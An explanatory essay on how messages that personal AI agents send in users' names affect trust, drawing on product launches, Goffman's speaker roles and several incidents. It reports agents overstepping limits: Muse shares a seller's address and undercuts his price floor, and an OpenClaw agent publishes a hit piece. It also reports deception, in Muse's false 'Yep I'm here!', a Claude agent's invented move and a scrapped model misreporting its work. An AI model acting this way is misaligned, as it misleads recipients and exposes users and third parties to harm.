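# How messages sent by AI agents change trust between people

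## What it means for an AI agent to speak for someone

A personal AI agent is a program that acts for its user, including by writing to other people. It can answer an email, text a friend or haggle with a stranger over a used car, using the user's accounts and name. The *sender* of a message is the person whose name it carries, whoever or whatever wrote it. The *recipient* is the person who receives it and forms a view of the sender from it. Software has helped people write for decades, from spellcheckers to the short replies that phones suggest, but the sender normally saw the words before they went out. With the agents that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic released in September and October 2026, the sender can choose not to see them. How this affects trust between sender and recipient depends first on how much the sender contributed to the message.

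### What the agents send, and when they ask first

Meta's Muse came out first, on September 8. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes a mostly free agent that people talk to in an app or in WhatsApp, and that can send email, fill in forms and negotiate for them. In one of the company's examples, Muse recalls friends' dietary restrictions before sending them invitations to a dinner party. Muse checks with the user before it sends an email or buys anything, and the user decides whether it can send mail or only read it. A second program, Sentinel, sits between Muse and the internet. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Sentinel allows each proposed action, blocks it or asks the user to decide. Users can grant permission for one task, service or transaction, or for a period of time, and lower-risk tasks they have already authorized go ahead without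 a new request. An email should therefore come up for approval, but a message that is part of a task the user has already authorized may not. This gap matters in the case of a keyboard that Muse sold without telling the seller.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on October 21 that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse accounts, CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Probably fewer have let the agent write to anyone.

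OpenAI followed on September 29 with Dots, which come with paid ChatGPT plans. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) tells users to give a dot goals and define in advance what it can do on its own. Users can set preferences through Custom Rules, and a separate check runs before the dot acts. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* adds that users can review the dot's work and pause it at any time. How much a person sees before a dot writes to somebody therefore depends a good deal on the rules that person has set.

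Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, tried one of OpenAI's Dots agents before launch. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), his dot declined a radio show request that clashed with his schedule, answered questions from his bookkeeper and drafted an email to a lawyer about a new vacation policy. If Newton did not read the refusal before it was sent, somebody at the radio show formed an impression of him from words he had never seen.

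Anthropic's Duet is the newest of these agents and the hardest to get. It opened on October 21 as a research preview with a waitlist, limited to US subscribers on the Pro and Max plans. In *Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI's personal AI assistant race with Duet*, Shao (2026) described it as a late entry in a contest for people's daily routines. There seem to be no public user numbers for Duet or Dots. In *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026), Anthropic promises an agent that "checks with you before it acts on your behalf". The detailed rule appears narrower. In *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue*, Pogorelec (2026) reported that Duet asks for approval of actions such as sending potentially sensitive messages, making payments or deleting information, and that the request shows the user the content and the recipients. This implies that Duet can send messages that don't count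 as sensitive without showing them to the user first.

In an invented conversation on Anthropic's product page *Claude Duet*, a café owner tells Duet to send a pitch deck to an investor, and Duet shows the owner a finished email and asks, "Send from you?" Earlier in the conversation, the owner pays for a health permit, and Duet reports that it has asked the county for an inspection on one of two dates. The conversation doesn't show the owner reading that request before Duet sent it. The request may have been a box on a form, and few people would mind either way, but a county official received it in the owner's name.

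Ordinary chatbots can also handle messages for their users. Claude can send, answer and forward mail from Gmail, and Tom's Guide's *Claude can now send Gmail emails* notes that it asks for approval by default. A user can turn that off, and replies then go out "sight-unseen", in 9to5Google's words. Since July 2026 Claude has also been able to send email through Microsoft 365 where an administrator allows it, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026). Claude also has a "Skip all approvals" setting, which lets it act without asking the user and without any automatic check. Anthropic advises people to stay close to work with real consequences, such as "messages sent as you". ChatGPT can write texts in the Messages app on a Mac, drawing on the user's whole message history, as AppleInsider's *ChatGPT can now control Messages on the Mac for some reason* (2026) reported in August.

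Asking the user for approval every time would not solve the problem, because people stop reading the requests. Anthropic said in a statement quoted by Pogorelec that "too many requests teach people to tap through them", and Meta executives told Axios much the same. Both companies therefore ask only about what they consider sensitive, and their examples mostly concern harm to the user, such as lost money, deleted files and leaked secrets. Duet's instructions forbid it to share passwords or full card numbers. It needs explicit consent to share health or financial details, though an instruction to send them can count as consent. Rules like these set the agent's *authority*, meaning what the sender has allowed it to say, reveal or agree to. They have much less to do with what a message means to the recipient. For example, they may not cover a condolence note, because it involves no money or passwords.

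### One invitation, answered three ways

Ruth texts Owen to ask whether he can come to dinner on Saturday. Owen's phone shows a few short replies, and he taps "Sounds great, see you then!" He didn't write the words, but he read them, knew what they committed him to, and could have tapped another reply or typed his own. Ruth learns that Owen wants to come but little else, because a stock phrase reveals little about the person who chose it.

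Suppose instead that Owen has given an agent access to his messages and calendar. It finds that he is free on Saturday and drafts a longer answer to Ruth, saying that he would love to come and will bring dessert, and asking how her mother is after the operation. Owen reads the draft, perhaps changes a word, and approves it. The question about Ruth's mother came from the software, which found the operation mentioned in an old thread, but Owen now knows that he has asked it and that he has promised to bring dessert.

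The agent can also send the same text while Owen is asleep, because weeks ago he told it to accept invitations from close friends whenever his calendar allowed. Ruth is touched and writes back about her mother's bad week, and the agent sends a kind reply. On Saturday Owen arrives without dessert and asks Ruth whether anything is new. Until then, she could not tell that he hadn't approved the first message himself, because the wording would have been the same if he had.

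The picked reply and the approved draft are both *assisted messages*, which AI suggested, drafted or edited and the sender chose or approved before they went out. The one the agent sent overnight is an *unreviewed message*. The important difference for trust is whether the sender read the words first.

People often approve messages without reading them. If Owen approves forty requests a day and taps through the one for Ruth, he has formally approved a draft without knowing what it says. Approving a whole plan at once can have a similar effect. Anthropic built this option into Claude Code, its programming tool, because users sometimes tune out repeated prompts. Claude shows the intended steps at the start, and the user can approve them together. That is sensible for software work, but in correspondence it could mean that Owen approves sending Ruth an answer without ever seeing it.

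Unreviewed messages also differ in how much the sender asked for. If Owen types "tell Ruth yes" and the agent writes the message, he knows the main thing it told her. If the agent sends a message under a standing rule, he knows nothing about the message until he checks. Muse keeps what Meta calls a complete audit trail, and Duet has a task list, but checking them works only if the record is accurate. Newsroom America reported that OpenAI scrapped a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. Dots run on the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI considers much better aligned.

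Researchers had a name for this kind of communication well before these products existed. Jeff Hancock, Mor Naaman and Karen Levy (2020), in *AI-Mediated Communication*, defined it as communication between people in which a computational agent operates on behalf of one of them by modifying, augmenting or generating messages to achieve that person's communication goals. The definition covers both autocorrect and the overnight reply to Ruth, but not a chat with a customer-service bot if no person is communicating through the bot. Because this range is so wide, Hancock and his colleagues listed dimensions on which such systems vary. One is autonomy, the degree to which the AI can work on messages without the sender's supervision, and Owen's three answers reflect different degrees of it. The definition applies whether or not Ruth knows that AI was involved. Telling her that AI wrote or sent the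 message is *disclosure*, a separate matter that lawmakers have begun to regulate.

### Whose words, and whose position

Autonomy measures how little the sender supervised, but it does not show which part of speaking the sender has given up. A distinction from the sociologist Erving Goffman's 1979 essay "Footing" is more useful for that. Goffman argued that the word "speaker" covers several roles that different people can fill. The *animator* utters the words. The *author* selects the sentiments and the wording. The *principal* is the person whose position the words express and who is committed to them. In casual talk one person usually fills all three roles, but when a press secretary reads out a statement that a speechwriter composed for a president, each role belongs to a different person.

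When Owen taps a suggested reply, he is roughly the animator, because his tap sends the words. He is the principal, because he does want to come. He is only partly the author, because he chose the sentiment from a short menu but wrote none of the phrases. When he approves a draft, his authorship shrinks to whatever he changed and his freedom to say no. But he still approves that particular message at that moment, and by doing so he takes a position toward Ruth.

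When Owen doesn't review a message, the agent both composes and sends it. Owen is then at most the principal, Goffman's term for the person who holds the position expressed and answers for it, and he may fill only part of that role. The acceptance expresses his position if he told the agent to say yes, but only a guess at it if the agent inferred from a free Saturday that he would like to come. He may have wanted the evening to himself. The question about the operation is even less likely to reflect what he was thinking, since he may not have thought about Ruth's mother in weeks. Ruth will still hold him to the whole message because it came under his name, so he may have to answer for a position he never held.

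OpenAI's marketing implies otherwise. The company's *Introducing dots* has a section headed "Dots are an extension of you", and the Japanese version, *dots のご紹介* (2026), uses the word *bunshin*, roughly a double or second self. There the company writes that a dot learns its user's preferences and way of thinking, and shows its worth when it delivers work as though the user had finished it, before the user thought to ask. On this view, an agent that knows Owen well enough just produces the words he would have written, only faster, and he is still their author because the agent learned from him.

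A well-informed agent's yes is decent evidence that Owen would have said yes, and a bookkeeper who asks which account an invoice belongs to may need only a good prediction of the answer. But it is poor evidence that Owen thought about Ruth that night, and when a message asks about a sick parent, that thought is most of what the recipient values. So how much the loss of authorship matters should depend on what the recipient is relying on the sender for.

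### What the recipient is trusting

Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions because you expect them to do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. They traced that willingness to beliefs about the other party's ability, benevolence (goodwill) and integrity. Integrity is a little broader than honesty, since it includes keeping to principles that you find acceptable.

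An agent can push these beliefs in different directions. Owen now answers within a minute and never double-books, so he may look more capable than he is, at least until the dessert doesn't arrive. The question about the operation raises Ruth's belief in his goodwill, but Saturday's conversation reverses that gain and may leave her belief lower than it was before. Once she works out what happened, her belief in his honesty is affected too, because a message in the first person told her he was wondering about her mother. She might reasonably still trust him to return a borrowed drill but stop believing his kind messages. A single rating of how much she trusts Owen would average these changes and could show almost no change overall.

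Ruth's trust in messages generally is separate from her trust in Owen, and it can fall even if Owen has never used an agent. Once she knows that millions of people have software that can write to her in their names, she may discount every warm message a little, including the ones that friends typed by hand. If Ruth thinks less of Owen for using an agent, he bears the result of his own choice, but if she trusts messages less, everyone who writes to her is worse off, while each agent user still saves time. The general discount may also protect individual users, because a friend who uses an agent when everybody does has not singled himself out as careless. An experiment that shows people one message, with or without an AI label, and asks about its sender measures trust in the sender and can easily miss changes in trust in messages generally.

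Most experiments so far have tested assisted messages. In some, participants chat live with suggested replies on their screens. In others, they read a message and learn that the sender wrote it with AI's help, often in a *vignette experiment*, where they judge people in an imaginary situation. In both kinds, the senders chose or approved the words, or participants had no reason to think they hadn't. Agents that can send messages without review reached large numbers of people only in September 2026, and there is still little evidence about them.

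The older results should apply reasonably well where recipients react to who composed the text, because software did most of the composing in both approved drafts and unreviewed messages. They are less safe to apply where the reaction depends on the sender having read and endorsed the words. In those cases, an unreviewed message could do more damage, or perhaps less if recipients blame the software and excuse the person. Each case below is therefore labeled as a picked reply, an approved draft or an unreviewed message.

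## Meta's Muse sells a keyboard without telling the seller

Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, wanted to sell an MX Keys Mini keyboard. In late September 2026 he listed it on Facebook Marketplace, Meta's service for second-hand sales, and let Muse deal with the buyers for a day so that he could skip the haggling. *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) quotes him as saying he went into it "like a guinea pig". Within a day a stranger came to Robb's building to collect the keyboard, but Robb didn't know that Muse had sold it. By his account, he had read none of the messages Muse sent the buyer.

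### The evening of the pickup

When Robb first gave Muse access to his Marketplace profile, which contained his pickup address, he granted it "always allow" permissions. He thought Muse would still check with him before it accepted an offer or told anyone where he lived. Instead, it negotiated with a buyer, agreed to what Robb later called "a lowball price", gave the address when the buyer asked, and arranged a pickup.

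The buyer reached the building at about 9:15 in the evening and messaged several times, but nobody came down. At 9:27 Muse replied from Robb's account, "Yep I'm here!", although Robb wasn't there. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. These times, given in Constantin (2026), *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*, come from a screenshot of what Muse told Robb late that night. None of the press reports quotes the buyer, so his side is known only through Muse's summary.

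In the same message, Muse told Robb that the false reply "is on me". It had already apologized to the buyer from Robb's account and offered to try again another day. Robb hadn't seen the apology either. He told Muse never to agree to a pickup again without checking with him first, and posted the screenshots on Threads, Meta's social network.

David Singleton, who works on Muse at Meta, replied on X that he had contacted Robb to investigate. He added that when Meta had looked into similar reports, it had consistently found that Muse was following direct instructions and had asked for permission correctly. Robb disputed that this applied to him, saying Muse hadn't asked about the sale until the buyer had turned up.

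On September 28 nobody outside Meta could tell who was right. Sood (2026) pointed out in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that the screenshots didn't show Muse overstepping a permission, and that Singleton's general remark didn't show that Robb had approved the sale. Three weeks later, Grantham-Philips reported that Robb had learned that Muse gave out the address under the "always allow" permissions. If so, both men may have described the events accurately. Muse had asked for permission once, during setup, and Robb had given it without realizing that it covered a stranger coming to his home.

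Robb and the buyer eventually made amends, though Grantham-Philips doesn't say how. Robb has since disconnected Muse from most of his apps and has been testing a rival agent, Grok Bot, but he would consider turning Muse back on.

### Whether Muse exceeded its authority

An agent exceeds its authority when it says, reveals or agrees to something the sender hasn't allowed. Muse probably stayed within the authority Robb's settings gave it when it gave out his address, but it went well beyond what he believed he had agreed to. The buyer couldn't see the settings or know what Robb believed. He saw Robb's account accept an offer and name a place to meet, and he had no reason to doubt that Robb was behind it.

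The buyer's view matters most for trust between the two men, because he acted on it by making the trip. If Robb says afterwards that his agent went too far, he is asking the buyer to excuse him because of a limit that the buyer couldn't have known about. (Whether the deal legally bound Robb is a separate question.)

Muse more clearly exceeded its authority in a less famous part of Robb's trial of the agent. Robb had set a minimum price for another item, and Muse seemingly suggested to a buyer that he would accept $100 less. Broad permission could not excuse this, because Robb had stated the limit. Meta acknowledged the error to the Associated Press without further comment.

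The message "Yep I'm here!" fits the concept less well. Even if Robb had authorized Muse to answer every question about the pickup, the answer would still have been false. An agent can cause trouble by exceeding its permissions or by saying something untrue while carrying out a task the user did authorize.

### What would have prevented each fault

Muse made four separate mistakes with the keyboard buyer, if not telling him it was an agent counts as one. There is no report that it did tell him. The obvious remedies are for Robb to read each message before Muse sends it, for messages to carry an AI label, or for Muse to have narrower permissions, and these would address different mistakes.

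| What Muse did | Reading first | AI label | Narrower permission | Belief about Robb most at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed to a low price | Prevents it | Doesn't prevent it | Prevents it if software enforces the limit | That he keeps his word, if he backs out |
| Gave out the address | Prevents it | Doesn't prevent it | Prevents it | Little at first; the risk falls on Robb |
| Said he was there | Prevents the lie, not the wait | Makes it easier to doubt | Only if the user foresees the problem | That he is honest and means well |
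| Didn't say an agent was writing | Doesn't prevent it | Prevents it | Doesn't prevent it | That he is honest, once the buyer finds out |

The buyer had no reason to complain about a low price unless Robb refused to honor it. A refusal would have damaged what Mayer and his colleagues call integrity, because Robb would have seemed to break a promise. He could have caught the low price by reading the offer. A price floor could have prevented it too, but Muse's handling of the other item suggests that a minimum typed into the instructions isn't enough. A separate program would have to block any offer below the minimum.

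Giving out Robb's address probably didn't hurt the buyer's opinion of him, and may even have made him look like a serious seller. But it exposed him to a stranger he hadn't chosen to trust. Robb lives in a building with security, and he told Grantham-Philips that it could have been far worse if a stranger had turned up at the home of someone more vulnerable. This was also the easiest mistake to prevent. Sood would let an agent answer repeated questions about whether an item is available, or bargain within a set range, but not decide when a stranger comes to the house. Under a rule like that, Robb would have had to give one approval, and he would still have been spared most of the haggling.

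The false reply did the most damage to the buyer's trust. Somebody who writes that he is there and then doesn't come down seems to be lying or playing a joke. Robb himself said it was "almost like teasing the guy". Requiring his approval for that one message would have helped only a little, because he didn't hear about the pickup until late that night and the buyer would have stood outside with no answer. A narrower permission would have helped only if Robb had thought in advance to forbid statements about where he was. If the message had been labeled as AI-written, the buyer might at least have wondered how a program knew whether Robb was at home.

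Without a label, the buyer had to attribute everything Muse did to Robb. Had he known about the agent, he might have put some of the blame on it, as people do in experiments with suggested replies. If he learns about it later, he may think of Robb as careless instead of as a liar, which is a judgment about ability rather than honesty. He may also trust messages less in general, and wonder the next time he buys something from a stranger whether the seller is reading what he writes.

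### How the sale compares with 695 reported failures

News reports favor striking details like a stranger at the door, so Robb's case could easily be a fluke. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers a comparison, drawn from two public collections of AI incidents, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database. Together they held 3,754 records on June 17, 2026. The keyboard sale happened three months later and is not among them. The researchers searched the records for agent products, an "agentic" tag, and the words "agent" and "bot" in titles, and had 950 candidates after removing duplicates. They checked these against the original reports and kept 695 in which a working system had failed in its dealings with people.

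They derived twelve kinds of failure from the incidents, starting with a random 200 and revising the definitions over more than sixteen rounds. One incident could count under several kinds. They also recorded the system's autonomy, which was low if a person took part in each step and high if the agent led while the person only handed over the task, approved proposals or watched. Two researchers separately coded a fifth of the incidents and mostly agreed. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was between 0.74 and 0.93 for the kinds of failure and 0.95 for autonomy.

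Of the 695 incidents, 242 involved high autonomy. The largest category overall was *boundary violation*, in which an agent does more than the user understood they had delegated. It covered 261 incidents, 91 of them at high autonomy. In one, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. Because the definition depends on what the user understood, Robb's sale would qualify even if Muse followed every setting.

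*Unclear agent role*, in which people don't know they are dealing with an AI or what role it has, covered 88 incidents, 25 of them at high autonomy. In one of the 25, an AI support agent at the software company Cursor answered customers as "Sam" and explained a login bug by citing a company policy that didn't exist. Customers took this as the company's official position, and some reportedly canceled their subscriptions. The message came through a channel they had reason to trust, just as Muse's messages about the keyboard came from a real seller's account.

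A third category, which Wang and her colleagues call *overextension of delegated authority*, fits the "always allow" setting. In these cases, a permission given for one purpose gradually extends to others. They found 44 such incidents, 28 of them at high autonomy.

These are counts of failures that somebody noticed and reported, so they don't show how often agents fail. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from differences between the counts. Nobody knows how many tasks went well at either level of autonomy, so the fact that boundary violations make up about 38% of the incidents at both levels doesn't show that independence makes no difference. The collection also leans toward severe outcomes, consumer products and English-language journalism. In a sample of 280 records that the search had passed over, 23 belonged in the study, which suggests that the search missed more than 200 in all.

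The counts also include many incidents that don't involve messages to other people, such as deleted files, bad code and chatbots talking to their own users. The high-autonomy category includes both agents whose users approved a plan in advance and agents whose users saw only a summary afterwards, so the figures can't separate reviewed messages from unreviewed ones. The study is more useful for its account of how approval steps fail. An agent can skip the step, the step can be missing for the one action that matters, or the person can approve without looking. In Robb's case, the approval step was missing for the address because he had unknowingly switched it off during setup.

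### Private details and the wrong recipient

Researchers can get closer to a failure rate by giving many agents the same tasks. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested fifteen agents in May 2026, before Muse was released, and none of them ran on a Meta model. The test uses a simulated workspace with apps such as a calendar, a to-do list and a messenger. Each of its 117 scenarios contains an ordinary request, some facts that the agent's message must include and others that it must leave out. The test is based on Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity*, which holds that sharing information is appropriate when it follows the norms of the setting the information came from. For example, a shopping list may be fine to send to a spouse but not to a colleague.

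On average, the agents included something they should have left out in 67.9% of scenarios, and twelve of the fifteen did so in more than half. Goel and Gurevych give separate results for six agents on the 24 scenarios that tested whether an agent would adjust a message to the person receiving it. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 12.5% of these, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 45.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in all of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro also completed more of the tasks than any other agent, so being good at the task did not guarantee discretion.

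The real rates are almost certainly lower, because Goel and Gurevych's search for scenarios favored cases where trial agents completed the task and leaked information. The test is meant to be harder than everyday use, so its results are better for ranking agents than for predicting how many of a person's emails will leak something. But the requests are ordinary. In one, Nora wants a status update, and the user, who is heading out, asks the agent to send her the remaining items on a to-do list. Claude Opus 4.7 sent her all twelve, including the plumber, the vet and the dry cleaner. In another, Claude Sonnet 4.6 put confidential personnel information about three employees into an update for a colleague of their manager.

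An agent can make people it has never written to trust its user less. The three employees in the second example weren't part of the conversation, but they would trust their manager less if they found out. The colleague who received the message might also hesitate to tell the manager anything. Veronica Rivera, who studies security and privacy at Georgia Tech, told Grantham-Philips that an agent reading your inbox also reads messages from friends and family, who may never have agreed to it.

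Goel and Gurevych told three of the agents to name the recipient, and what would be appropriate to tell that person, before writing anything. In the scenarios about the wrong recipient, this instruction cut leaks from 60.9% to 17.2% of the runs in which the agents didn't refuse the task, and task completion rose from 45.8% to 88.9%. A separate program that censored finished drafts worked much worse. It reduced leaks across all the scenarios, but it had no information about each message's purpose and removed so much that task completion fell from 63.3% to 22.5%.

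The instruction makes the agent think about who will read its message, as a considerate sender does when reading a draft, but even a careful sender can miss things. *PrivacyFlow* (2026), which proposes a method for agents to check their own disclosures, distinguishes three ways private facts get out. An agent can state the fact or give more detail than the task needs. It can put the fact where too many people will see it, such as in a calendar entry or a group thread. Or it can leave the fact out but include enough context for the recipient to infer it from what they already know. A sender who checks a draft for secrets could easily approve a message of the last kind.

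Robb's address raises a slightly different problem. A buyer collecting a keyboard needs to know where to go, so the address was suitable for the buyer to have, but Muse was wrong to send it before Robb had agreed to the sale. An agent that checks only whether information suits its recipient could still make this mistake and send a stranger to the seller's home.

### An attack with nobody's name on it

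In February 2026 an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software for building autonomous agents. According to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small performance improvement, and Shambaugh closed the proposal, which was clearly AI-generated. The agent replied with a link to the post. It had gone through his past contributions to build a case that he was a hypocrite, according to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*. In the post, quoted in 404 Media's *Ars Technica pulls article with AI fabricated quotes about AI generated article*, the agent complained that Shambaugh had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors"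 and accused him of gatekeeping. Wang and her colleagues count the episode as a boundary violation because the agent's task was to contribute code, but it attacked a volunteer's reputation.

Unlike the keyboard buyer, Shambaugh knew he was dealing with an AI, but he didn't know whose it was. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the AI Incident Database's copy of one of his blog posts, describes an agent "of unknown ownership". For days nobody claimed responsibility, and the agent stayed active on GitHub. He could reject its code and answer it in public, but it had no job, friends or standing among programmers to lose by behaving badly.

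The person running the agent came forward anonymously in mid-February. In The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, he calls the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software by itself. He had given it its own accounts and switched it between several AI models. He says he neither commissioned the post nor read it before publication, and he apologized to Shambaugh. If that is true, the post was an unreviewed message like the ones Muse sent. There is only his word for it, and 404 Media notes that much of the supposed agent behavior on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, turned out to be people pretending to be agents.

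Even after the apology, Shambaugh couldn't find out whether the operator had done this before, or watch what the operator did next. The companies behind the models were just as hard to pursue, because the agent switched between several models and it was hard to tell which had written the post. The AI Incident Database lists both the model and the person who deployed the agent as unknown.

The keyboard buyer was better placed than Shambaugh because he had Robb's name, account and address, and he left a bad rating the same evening. Muse misled him by writing as Robb, but that also meant he knew whom to complain to, and Robb could later make amends in person or at least under his own name. Robb bore the consequences, though he hadn't known what Muse was writing from his account. If the messages had been labeled as coming from Muse on behalf of Matt Robb, the buyer would have known both that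 an AI agent was writing and who was responsible for it. Shambaugh knew only that he was dealing with an agent. He has warned that agents that nobody answers for are breaking down the basic trust the internet runs on, and open-source projects are especially exposed because they depend on accepting work from strangers.

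## Anthropic staff let agents bargain with their colleagues

In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees tried a market in which every trader was an agent. For a week, copies of Claude bought and sold the employees' own belongings for them, and nobody reviewed the agents' messages. The employees then met to hand over the goods. They all knew that agents had done the trading, unlike the man who came for Matt Robb's keyboard, who had no idea that he had been writing to an agent. *Project Deal* (2026), which Anthropic published in April, is a rare account of a group of people who know each other and all knowingly use agents.

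### A market with no approvals

The participants were volunteers from the San Francisco office. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, the prices they had in mind and how their agent should behave. Anthropic built each agent's instructions from the answers. Each agent had $100 to spend, and its user later received a gift card for that amount, plus what the agent had earned and minus what it had spent.

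The agents traded in Slack, the company's messaging platform. Software picked agents at random, and on its turn an agent could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. Nobody could intervene once trading began, and the agents never asked their users to approve a price. Anthropic says in a footnote that it doesn't think people should deploy agents this way in the real world.

Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, with the same people and goods. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. The results of one all-Opus market determined who got what. Employees could watch one market of each kind on Slack, but they didn't know how the markets differed or which one's results would be used.

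In that market the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, from more than 500 listed items. Participants rated the fairness of individual deals on a seven-point scale, where 1 meant unfair to one party and 7 unfair to the other, and the ratings stayed close to 4. Some purchases were odd, such as a snowboard identical to one the buyer already owned. But most participants said they would do it again, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. The 46% represents between 24 and 28 people, because 61 of the 69 participants started the survey and 52 finished it.

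### What a stronger model was worth

People with Haiku agents got worse deals. Anthropic compared 44 items that an Opus agent sold in one mixed market and a Haiku agent sold in the other. The Opus agents got $3.64 more on average. In a second estimate, which used all four markets and also accounted for the buyer's model, Opus sellers got $2.68 more for the same item and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. Opus users also completed about two more deals each.

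These gaps are large relative to the median price of $12 but small in dollars. At about five deals per person, someone with a Haiku agent would have ended the week perhaps $13 worse off, not counting the deals the agent failed to make. A few gaps were much wider. One seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and for $38 when Haiku did.

Participants showed little sign in the survey that they had noticed. On the seven-point scale, they rated the fairness of deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Twenty-eight participants had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked what they had bought and sold in each, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 the Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. With so few people, a modest difference in satisfaction could have gone undetected.

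The survey showed participants their results from all four markets, and many still didn't prefer what Opus had got them. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies how conventions form in groups of AI agents, suggests in *Who governs the swarm?* (2026) that people could see the deal they got but not the deal they might have got. That is how an ordinary market works, but it doesn't quite fit this one, because participants could compare their results. A likelier reason is that the results contained different items, and someone who finally gets rid of an armchair probably won't mind that it sold for three dollars less.

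### A nice negotiator and an invented house move

One participant, Mark, told Claude that in a market full of his coworkers "it's important to be thought of as nice and not a haggler". Another, Brian, wanted his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first" when buying.

Mark's request seems to have cost him no money. Participants who asked for aggressive bargaining were no more likely to sell their items, as far as Anthropic could tell, and didn't pay less for what they bought. They did sell for about $6 more, but nearly all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set in their interviews. These results cover only sales and prices, though, and nobody asked Mark's coworkers whether he had come across as nice, which was the reputation he had asked for.

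It's unclear how much credit he should get if he did. He made one considerate decision in an interview, and the agent was then patient on his behalf in every conversation. His coworkers also couldn't tell from a friendly message whether he had asked for that tone or Claude was friendly with everyone.

How much an agent's manner reveals about its user depends on how much the user's instructions shape its behavior, and the evidence on that conflicts. Anthropic's *Project Swap*, published in September 2026, describes a more controlled sequel in which employees in six offices sent agents to swap books. It reports that when the company re-ran the trading dozens of times with different models and instructions, the model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. But *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) summarizes a 2025 experiment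 in which Imas and colleagues had people write their own prompts for negotiating agents, and results varied more than when people negotiated with each other. If Anthropic's result holds generally, a hard bargain is mostly evidence of which model a colleague uses. If the result from Imas and colleagues does, Brian's coworkers may be right to hold the lowballing against him.

The book swap also gives some idea of how well agents represent their users' tastes. After a five-minute chat, the agents' rankings of ten books agreed with their users' rankings on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but an agent may still praise a colleague's book that its user doesn't want to read.

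Two agents were arranging for one employee to spend a day with another's dog when the agent acting for a participant called Alé apologized for a slow reply, explaining that "life got busy with moving into my new place". The agent had made up the move. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person chatting online instead of writing as an agent. The outing went ahead, and nobody was left waiting outside a building, as Robb's buyer had been.

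Everyone in the market knew that Alé hadn't typed the sentence, but this didn't prevent the falsehood or expose it. The sentence could still have been true, since the agents had interviewed their users and might have heard about a real move. If a colleague had then asked about the new place, Alé would have had to explain. Baronchelli quotes Thomas Hobbes's rule that a person who authorizes a representative is bound by what the representative agrees to. The participants had accepted something like that for prices and goods, but it is hard to see how their authorization could make a false claim about moving house true.

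Another agent in the same market avoided the problem by writing openly as an agent. Mikaela had told her agent that it could buy itself a small present, and it offered a colleague's agent $3 for 19 ping-pong balls, explaining that "my human told me I could buy one thing under $5". That was its only claim about Mikaela, and it was true. Writing about the user in the third person doesn't guarantee accuracy, but it removes a reason to invent details about the user's life.

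Promises could cause more trouble between colleagues than invented facts. *Trilemma* (2026) describes simulations in which agents negotiated over work tasks for imaginary employees. When one agent said its employee would stop pursuing a task, the other thanked her with "I owe you one; whenever you want to spend it." Some agents offered their employee's help to get a colleague to give way, although their job was only to settle who did which task. Some of the offers were just figures of speech, but a colleague who takes one seriously may ask for the favor from somebody who doesn't know about it, and a refusal would look like a broken promise.

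### Why nobody reported a falling-out

Anthropic reports no damage to anyone's relationships, but it didn't measure trust between the colleagues before or after the market. The survey asked about deals, and a person can consider a price fair and still think less of the coworker whose agent bargained hard for it. Anthropic also had no comparison group of employees who haggled for themselves.

The participants were also easy to please. They had volunteered, they worked for the company that makes Claude, and Anthropic says they had "a possibly abnormal willingness" to let AI play a large part in their lives. Their workplace has become less typical since. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents there were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Seventeen of the 69 participants never finished the survey,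 and anyone who was annoyed could well have been among them.

If relationships really were unharmed, there are several possible explanations, but they remain guesses because the experiment varied none of the conditions they involve.

Everyone in the experiment had agreed to take part and knew about the agents from the start, so nobody had to reread a friendly exchange and wonder who had written it. Volunteers expect some silliness, such as the agent that haggled as a down-on-his-luck cowboy because its user, Rowan, had asked it to. Robb's buyer had not been told about an agent beforehand and had not agreed to deal with one.

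Both sides used agents, so no employee spent time writing careful messages to a colleague's software. This may matter more than the other conditions, and it is the one ordinary users are most likely to lack, because many of the people they write to have no agent. A market in which half the employees bargained for themselves would test how much it matters.

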